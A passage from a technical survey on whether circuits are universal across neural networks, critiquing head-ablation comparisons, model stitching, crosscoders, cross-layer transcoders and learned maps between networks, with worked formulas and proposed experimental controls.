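The other tasks were completing a sentence with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in. The next table gives the main effects on accuracy. "Task-specific" heads are those with the attention pattern that Xu expected the task to need.

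| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Task-specific, −69 | Task-specific, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Task-specific, −38; previous-token, −28 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| City | Task-specific, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

In Pythia, removing the heads first selected for the city task raised accuracy by 37 points. Most of these heads attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and the table shows the result after Xu excluded heads of that kind. In OLMo, the task-specific heads for sequences are all in the first layer, where removing random heads also lowered accuracy, by 58 points on average.

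Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main type of head with a similar effect. The last row seems to contradict this, since OLMo and OLMoE both depend mainly on previous-token heads in the city task. OLMo loses 32 of its 79 points and OLMoE loses 38 of its 91, or about 41% of their accuracy in each case. These two models also have the most similar training data.

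Still, most of the comparisons between models show different profiles. A profile shows which of several attention patterns best predicts which heads are important in a model, but the model could also have important heads that fit none of the patterns. Different profiles therefore can't establish that the complete circuits differ.

### Does GPT-2 small fail the indirect-object task?

Xu concludes that GPT-2 small can't do the indirect-object task, because the right name had the top score on only 13% of prompts and scored higher than the wrong name on only 57%. The 57% conflicts with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same comparison in the original study.

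Prompt wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because Xu's template closely resembles the original sentences. The scoring doesn't explain it either, since the 57% and the 99.3% both come from comparing the same two names. The 99.5% in *The Same But Different* also agrees with the original result.

The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. Xu's results list it as "GPT-2 124M". In Xu's companion paper, that name refers not to the model OpenAI released in 2019 but to one with GPT-2's design, trained from scratch on a collection of web pages called FineWeb-10B using the open training program nanoGPT. Xu's indirect-object paper doesn't specify which weights it used, so this is an inference, but it would account for the whole discrepancy.

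Moghadasi and Ghaderi got 79.7% accuracy for a different reason. They used the real GPT-2 small but counted an answer as correct only if the model predicted the right name as the next word. Accuracy was 92.5% without the prompts about "the keys".

Xu's three-model comparison doesn't depend on the GPT-2 result, but Xu describes a billion parameters as the scale at which models in the study begin to solve the task reliably. That can't be a general threshold, because GPT-2 small and BLOOM-560M both solve the task with fewer parameters. In English, BLOOM-560M chose the right name over the wrong one every time.

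### Which concepts, which layers and how circuits grow

Wilam divides universality into three questions: which concepts have dedicated circuits, where those circuits are, and how they grow from layer to layer. The main measure is the share of a concept's active units that are dedicated to it, meaning that the concept's keyword alone does not activate them. Wilam applies this measure to Python and Rust concepts in Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder.

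The two models' results broadly agreed on the first question, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.67. In both models, Rust concepts had a larger share of dedicated units than Python concepts, by a factor of 2.9 in Qwen and 2.1 in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes a keyword's meaning less ambiguous.

The two models differed on the other two questions. For both languages, the share of dedicated units peaked much later in Qwen than in DeepSeek. The circuits also grew differently. For six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break", the number of active units in Qwen rose sharply at layers 2 and 3, while in DeepSeek it stayed close to zero until layers 10 to 12 and then climbed smoothly.

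Together, the last two findings make the location of DeepSeek's peak uncertain. If its circuits are nearly empty before layer 10, the peak at layers 6 to 7 is a share calculated from very few units, at least for those six keywords, and could reflect the activation threshold more than the computation. The threshold also excludes some information in Qwen, where a simple classifier could distinguish a concept from its bare keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer.

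There is causal evidence for only one of the four combinations of model and language, Python in Qwen. Wilam zeroed the units dedicated to Python concepts and compared the damage with that from zeroing random sets of the same size. Of the seven concepts listed, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed. The effects were small, with the largest a change of 0.054 in log probability, or about 5% in relative probability. For DeepSeek, the only evidence for the claims about location and growth is the units' activity.

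The agreement about concepts resembles Han and colleagues' finding that the same pairs of tasks tend to share neurons in different models. Both are compatible with Xu's results, because models can agree on rankings like these while using different components and methods.

### What else differs between the models

These studies compare models that usually differ in several respects at once, as the following table shows.

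| Comparison | Architecture | Training data | Tokenizer | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | Different | Same | Same | Different |
| Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder | Different | Different | Different | Different |

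The studies in the first two rows found similar circuits, and both kept something important the same. The studies in the other rows emphasize differences, and they varied everything. This could mean that circuits diverge when enough factors change, but the studies also used different standards for similarity. The first two looked for the same general steps, while the studies by Bhardia and colleagues and by Xu tested whether the same type or number of heads was mainly responsible for performing the task.

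Agreement between models from one developer is also weak evidence of universality. The Qwen models probably share much of their design and training data, so they provide less evidence than four independent models would.

Most model families in these comparisons are represented by a single training run, so differences due to chance can be mistaken for effects of design. Xu shows how large chance differences can be by training a transformer with 51 million parameters from six random starts. The training data were simple stories, some of which include a secret code that the model must later recall. All six versions learned to retrieve the code.

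In one version, accuracy depended mostly on four heads in the first layer. Removing them lowered it from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer made no difference. In the other five versions, the heads that Xu's method selected were all in the last three of the eight layers. The architecture, data and tokenizer were the same each time, so the random initialization can apparently determine whether the main heads are in the early or late layers.

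Removing the selected heads from a second version of the model lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the four first-layer heads at the positions that mattered in the first version lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes that both versions use those four heads. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the same four positions should have no special importance in another run. Xu's random control for the second version removed heads only from the last two layers, so perhaps removing any four first-layer heads would have done similar damage.

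Larger models may vary less between runs. We can't tell from Xu's three billion-parameter models because each was trained only once, and Xu acknowledges that retraining might change the main type of head. Wilam similarly notes that, with only two code models, a difference between them could come from the data, the architecture, the course of training or the starting weights.

Some of the disagreement could even arise within one network, where repeated searches can return different circuits that work equally well.

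### A design that would separate the causes

To find out which factor matters, researchers would need to train models that differ in one respect at a time:

1. Choose two architectures, two sets of training data and two tokenizers. Train a model for each of the eight combinations from five random starts, which gives 40 models.
2. Compare checkpoints that have about the same logit difference on the task, so that a difference in skill doesn't look like a difference in method.
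3. Use prompts in which every name is a single token for both tokenizers, as Xu did.
4. In each model, search several times for the heads that fill each role. Ablate each group and record the share of the logit difference that disappears.
5. Compare the resulting profiles between models.

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m can both do the indirect-object task, so the models could be small. Suppose one model loses 60% of its logit difference without its S-inhibition heads and 20% without its previous-token heads, while another loses 50% and 40%. The distance between their profiles is 10 + 20 = 30 points. The effect of the training data is then

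average distance between models that differ in data and random start − average distance between models that differ only in random start.

If these averages are 40 and 12 points, different data adds 28 points. If changing both the tokenizer and the random start gives an average of 14, the tokenizer adds only 2. Wang, Ge and colleagues used the same logic when they compared Pythia with Mamba and with another Pythia, but they measured correlations rather than causal effects. To test whether the 28 points could be due to chance, researchers could repeatedly shuffle the data labels among models that are otherwise alike and recompute the difference. They should also calculate the effect of data separately for each architecture, since it might be larger in one than in the other.

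An easier first step would use the small Pythia models that Trott studied, which already have nine training runs each. Someone could repeat Xu's head ablations on every run of a model size that does the task well. If the most important type of head differed between those runs, random starts alone might explain why it also differs between Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE.

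## Learned mappings between networks and the transfer of circuits

Researchers can also learn the correspondence between two networks from data. They run both networks on the same inputs and fit a function that converts one network's activations into the other's, or fit one set of features to both. They can then test an intervention from one network in the other, even if the networks differ in size. However, a flexible enough function can perform some of the computation itself and make unrelated networks seem to match.

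### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching runs the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, with a learned map in between. The map is usually affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

T(h) = hP + c,

where h is A's activation and T(h) is what B receives. Suppose each activation is a single number, and three texts give 1, 2 and 3 in A and 3, 5 and 7 in B. Then P = 2 and c = 1 fit perfectly. For longer lists, P has a row for each coordinate of A and a column for each coordinate of B, so the networks can differ in width. An affine map can also undo the rotations that *Features of SAEs are universal* found between training runs. Cross-model patching between a network and its fine-tuned copy is the special case where T leaves h unchanged.

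One way to fit the map is to make T(h) as close as possible to B's own activation on the same text. Another is to adjust the map until B's late layers give the same outputs as A. The second goal is easier to satisfy because any activation that leads to the right output is acceptable, including one that B would never produce on its own.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, matched activations in three pairs of language models. Each pair came from one family. They trained a map U from the smaller model to the larger and a map D back again, minimizing

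‖U(a) − b‖² + ‖D(b) − a‖² + α‖D(U(a)) − a‖² + α‖U(D(b)) − b‖²,

where a and b are the two models' activations on the same token. The last two terms encourage the maps to undo each other. The table gives the models' average loss on web text, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller first, larger last | Larger first, smaller last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
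| GPT-2 small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals and conclude that the smaller model limits their performance. That conclusion fits GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 Medium, which does about as well as GPT-2 small alone. The other five combinations do worse than either of the models they combine. Gemma 2 9B's loss rises by 0.92 when its early layers come from the 2B model, so the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the right token falls by about 60%.

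Mapping the smaller model's activation into the larger model's space and back raised the smaller model's loss by at most 0.02. This test shows that the maps preserve information, but it doesn't show whether the larger model can use that information, because it never runs the larger model's layers.

### Carrying an intervention across

A map fitted on ordinary text can also carry an intervention. If adding the direction v changes A's behavior, the matching direction in B is

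T(h + v) − T(h) = vP.

The constant c cancels out. Chen and colleagues tried this with directions that make a Gemma model answer in a given language. They took the difference between the average activations on text in that language and on English text, scaled it to length 1, and changed each activation to

h + (z − h · v)v,

where z is the typical value of h · v on text in that language. If z is 5 and h · v is 1, this adds 4v. They recalculated z in the receiving model. The transferred direction worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

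They also transferred a feature from GPT-2 small that pushes a later head's attention onto the first token, which in effect switches the head off. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the feature's contribution reduced one head's attention to the first token, as expected, but the feature had the opposite effect on another head. GPT-2 Medium has so many heads that finding one that responds as expected is weak evidence that the feature has kept its role.

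Features that track sentence structure, such as one that is active at the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that track meaning mostly transferred either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for more specific meanings. But they measured transfer here by correlation, so this result doesn't show that the features have the same causal effects.

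Other methods differ in what they map between models. *PRISM* (2026) reduces each model's activations to their main directions of variation before fitting a linear map from a smaller model to a larger one. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* maps importance scores instead of activations, and trains the map so that the resulting circuit is faithful in the larger model. This training could find a good circuit even if the smaller model's scores didn't help, so a useful control would be to scramble those scores before training.

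Linear maps transfer classifiers much less well between model families than within one, at least in small models. A sports-news classifier moved from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B was 97% accurate, close to the 98.6% of one trained directly on the 3B model. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71%, against 50% for guessing, and a classifier for positive and negative reviews did little better than guessing. Fitting the Gemma–Qwen map on the sports task itself should have helped but lowered accuracy to 50%, so the fitting procedure may be partly responsible for the poor transfer. One pair of families is also too few to determine how well maps between families work in general.

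### Swapping only what both networks use

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) explains why a successful stitch can mislead. Suppose network A stores a count twice but uses only the first copy. A stitch can pass the second copy to network B, and B will answer correctly even though that copy has no effect on A's own answer. A stitch also replaces B's whole activation, so it needs only one working activation for each answer and doesn't have to reproduce the other ways B's activations vary.

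Grant's method learns a rotation Q for each network, with an adjustable scale, that gathers the information both networks use into the first k coordinates. It then swaps only those coordinates:

new h₁ = Q₁⁻¹[(I − K)Q₁h₁ + KQ₂h₂],

where I is the identity matrix and K keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. If the rotated activations are (5, 1) in network 1 and (8, 7) in network 2, and k = 1, the new rotated activation is (8, 1). Network 1 should now behave as if its count were 8. Training uses swaps in both directions, and also swaps between two inputs to the same network, which discourage the method from including information that the network doesn't use. The final score is the accuracy on new swaps in whichever direction does worse.

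Grant tested the method on small networks that read 1 to 20 object tokens and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. For two recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one token to the next, swapping as few as four dimensions was enough to transfer the behavior. Stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 map, whose output varies in only two dimensions. Stitching's better score doesn't mean that it found more similarity, because its task was easier.

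Swaps between a recurrent network and a transformer mostly failed, although two standard correlational measures suggested that their activations were similar. The networks solve the task in different ways. The recurrent network stores a running count, but the transformer recalculates the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so changing its activation at one position doesn't reset the count.

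Networks with the same design can differ too. Some of Grant's recurrent networks had to round the count to a multiple of three or give its remainder after division by four. Each stored a number that could be swapped between its own inputs, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. Grant also found that swapping activations between fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model worked better when the copies were tuned toward the same style of text than when they were tuned toward different styles.

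### One set of features for two networks

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads two networks at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in a preliminary research note. Its inputs are the activations a and b of networks A and B on the same token. It converts them into a single list of feature activations,

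f = ReLU(E₁a + E₂b + e),

and then reconstructs each network's activation from that list:

â = V₁f + d₁ and b̂ = V₂f + d₂.

The matrices E₁, E₂, V₁ and V₂ and the constants e, d₁ and d₂ are all learned. If v₁ and v₂ are the columns of V₁ and V₂ that belong to a feature, the loss is

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ × the sum over features of f(‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖),

where λ sets the strength of the last term. That term penalizes active features, so most of them stay at zero on any given token. For example, a feature with activation 2, v₁ = (3, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1) adds (6, 0) to A's reconstruction and (0, 2) to B's, and its penalty is λ × 2 × (3 + 1) = 8λ. The feature can point in different directions in the two networks, so nobody has to match their coordinates.

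To decide whether a feature is shared, researchers compare the lengths of v₁ and v₂:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖v₂‖ − ‖v₁‖) / the larger of the two lengths).

Δ is 0.5 for a feature with equal lengths in A and B, 0 for one that only A uses, and 1 for one that only B uses. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as specific to one model if Δ is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A feature with length 1 in A and 3 in B has a Δ of 0.83, so it counts as neither.

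Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. About 99% of the features were shared, or at least not specific to either model. Most of the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or even opposed directions. The fine-tuned model may use the concepts these features represent in a new way.

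### Why some "specific" features are really shared

The penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. Suppose a feature always has activation 1 and its true contribution to a model has size s. If the crosscoder uses a direction of length v, that feature's part of the loss is

(s − v)² + λv,

which is smallest at v = s − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the chat model gives a length of 2.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model gives a length of 0. The crosscoder then labels the feature chat-only, although the base model has it too.

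A second problem is that the crosscoder can represent one shared concept with two features, one for each model. Because the penalty adds the two lengths, it is no larger for these two features than for one shared feature.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature labeled chat-only, they measured how well a scaled version of it explained the base model's activations, compared with the chat model's. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder labeled chat-only had at least one of the problems. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, instead of penalizing the lengths. This largely removed both problems, and the features it labeled chat-only helped explain why the two models made different predictions.

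Other work suggests caution about features labeled as specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that these features tend to activate more often and respond to several unrelated things. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that reserving some features for each model doesn't solve the problem, because many of these still represent shared concepts. Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that a crosscoder mostly failed to isolate a change made by fine-tuning, while an autoencoder trained on the differences between the models' activations succeeded.

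In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) used a related design for vision models. Their autoencoder takes any one model's activations and reconstructs those of all the others. To judge whether a feature is shared, they measured the entropy of its activity across models, which is highest when the feature is active equally often in each.

None of these measures shows that two networks share a circuit. The networks may share a feature but compute it from different earlier features, or use it for different purposes.

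### Cross-layer transcoders

To compare circuits, researchers need to know how features in one layer affect those in later layers. A transcoder helps by acting as a sparse substitute for an MLP block. It reads the block's input and uses a few active features to predict its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If zᵢ is the list of feature activations at layer i, the predicted output of the MLP block at layer 3 is

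ŷ₃ = W₁₃z₁ + W₂₃z₂ + W₃₃z₃,

plus a constant. A feature that persists through ten layers then appears once in the circuit instead of ten times. Anthropic researchers used this method in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* to replace the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model and trace how its features affect one another.

Cross-layer transcoders don't always accurately reproduce the MLP blocks they replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested them in an image model. Replacing only the late MLP blocks hardly changed the model's performance, but replacing every block at every position reduced it. Ordinary transcoders did about as well. The main advantage of cross-layer transcoders is that they show directly how much each layer contributes to later ones.

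### Universal Circuits

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extend cross-layer transcoders to pairs of large vision models and call the results Universal Circuits. The features span the layers of both models, and the training loss rewards sparsity and correct final outputs. For a class such as "rabbit", they prune the features to get a circuit for each model, then keep the features found in both.

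This intersection typically had a few hundred features for each pair of models. On its own, it kept 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. The two models also shared hundreds of other features that remained after pruning in only one of them. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that the models weight shared concepts differently.

They also moved a class from one model to the other without any gradient steps in the receiving model. This shows that the shared features can change what the receiving model does as well as describe its activity. The transfer still depended on training that involved the receiver, because the features had already been fitted to both models' activations.

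They conclude that large vision models use shared algorithms that span many layers. The accuracy figures support this less directly than they seem to, because they are relative to the full circuit, not the original model. If a model is 85% accurate and its full circuit is 70% accurate, keeping 89% to 98% of the circuit's accuracy means an accuracy of 62% to 69%. Features near the output could also account for much of the retained accuracy. Two models that recognize rabbits will both have something that is active for rabbits in the last layers, however different their earlier layers are. Removing the shared features one layer at a time would show how much the early ones contribute.

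A cross-layer transcoder can also hide differences between circuits. Suppose the answer is 1 only if a, b and c are all 1. Network A first computes "a and b" and then combines the result with c, while network B first computes "b and c" and then combines that with a. A single transcoder feature could compute

ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

from the first layer's input and write the answer directly into the second layer's output. That feature would work for both networks, so their circuits would look identical. The transcoder would still need features for "a and b" and "b and c" to reconstruct the first layers' outputs, but these would appear to lead nowhere. Perturbing the original networks would reveal the difference, because removing "a and b" breaks A's answer and does nothing to B's.

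### When the map can match anything

The most serious objection to learned maps comes from research that compares a network with an algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the usual method, distributed alignment search, which Grant later adapted to pairs of networks. For the indirect-object task, it works like this:

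1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the giver is the first or second person named.
2. Learn an invertible map of the network's activation and reserve some of the mapped coordinates for that variable.
3. Replace those coordinates with their values from another sentence, undo the map, and run the rest of the network.
4. Check whether the network now gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

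In "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the giver is the second person named and the answer is "Mary". If the swapped-in value represents the giver as the first person named, the answer should become "John". The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

The original method allows only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

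1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The argument relies mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a unique activation, the map can identify the input from its activation, as a lookup table would, and compute the algorithm's output. It can then select an activation that makes the network produce that output. In this case the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only encodes the input and outputs the result.

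Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for the indirect-object task like the one above. A nonlinear map scored 100% on models with random, untrained weights. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model violates the fifth assumption. The map also worked, though less well, on trained versions of the two smallest models, neither of which can do the task.

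Linear maps behaved quite differently. In the 410-million-parameter model, their score roughly followed the model's ability during training and approached 100% only at the end. Intuitively, this favors linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

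The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm, but the same reasoning applies to two networks, A and B. If A's activation identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute A's answer and give B an activation that produces it, even if B doesn't compute anything the way A does.

The main reply is to keep maps simple and test them on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on unseen sentences when the names had occurred in training but did poorly when the names were new. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model represents their order. But this doesn't settle how simple a map has to be. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise see no principled way to balance simplicity against accuracy.

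Even a linear map can memorize its training data. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 coordinates, so an affine map fitted on 513 or fewer tokens can usually reproduce any targets exactly, including random ones.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an interpretation, and treat this as separate from the question of what that interpretation is.

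### Controls for a learned map

These controls help show whether a good score comes from the networks or from the map.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights | The score is nearly as high |
| Shuffled pairs | Pair A's activation on each input with B's activation on a different input, then fit the map | The score on new inputs stays high |
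| Held-out task | Fit the map on general text or other tasks, then test it on the task of interest | The score collapses |
| Reverse direction | Also map from B to A | Only one direction works |
| Another training run | Map between two copies of B with different random starts | This score is also low, so a low score between A and B says little |

The untrained control matters most when the map joins early layers. A random early layer still gives different words different activations, so a map can pass the words to B and leave B's remaining layers to do the whole task. If the map still works in the shuffled control, B probably needs only a typical activation from it.

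A perturbation can test whether a step of a circuit transfers from one network to another. Researchers could find the direction that S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small use to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and map it into GPT-2 Medium. They should fit the map on text without indirect-object sentences. They would then remove the mapped direction from GPT-2 Medium and compare the effect with the effects of removing GPT-2 Medium's own S-inhibition direction and removing random directions sent through the same map.

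Suppose the logit difference falls by 2.0 when researchers remove the model's own direction, by 1.5 when they remove the mapped direction, and by 0.1 when they remove a random one. After subtracting the effect of the random direction from both, removing the mapped direction has (1.5 − 0.1) / (2.0 − 0.1) = 74% of the effect of removing the model's own. This would be good evidence that the two models use the same signal at that step. To find out whether they also compute the signal in the same way, researchers would have to repeat the test on the earlier duplicate-token and induction heads.
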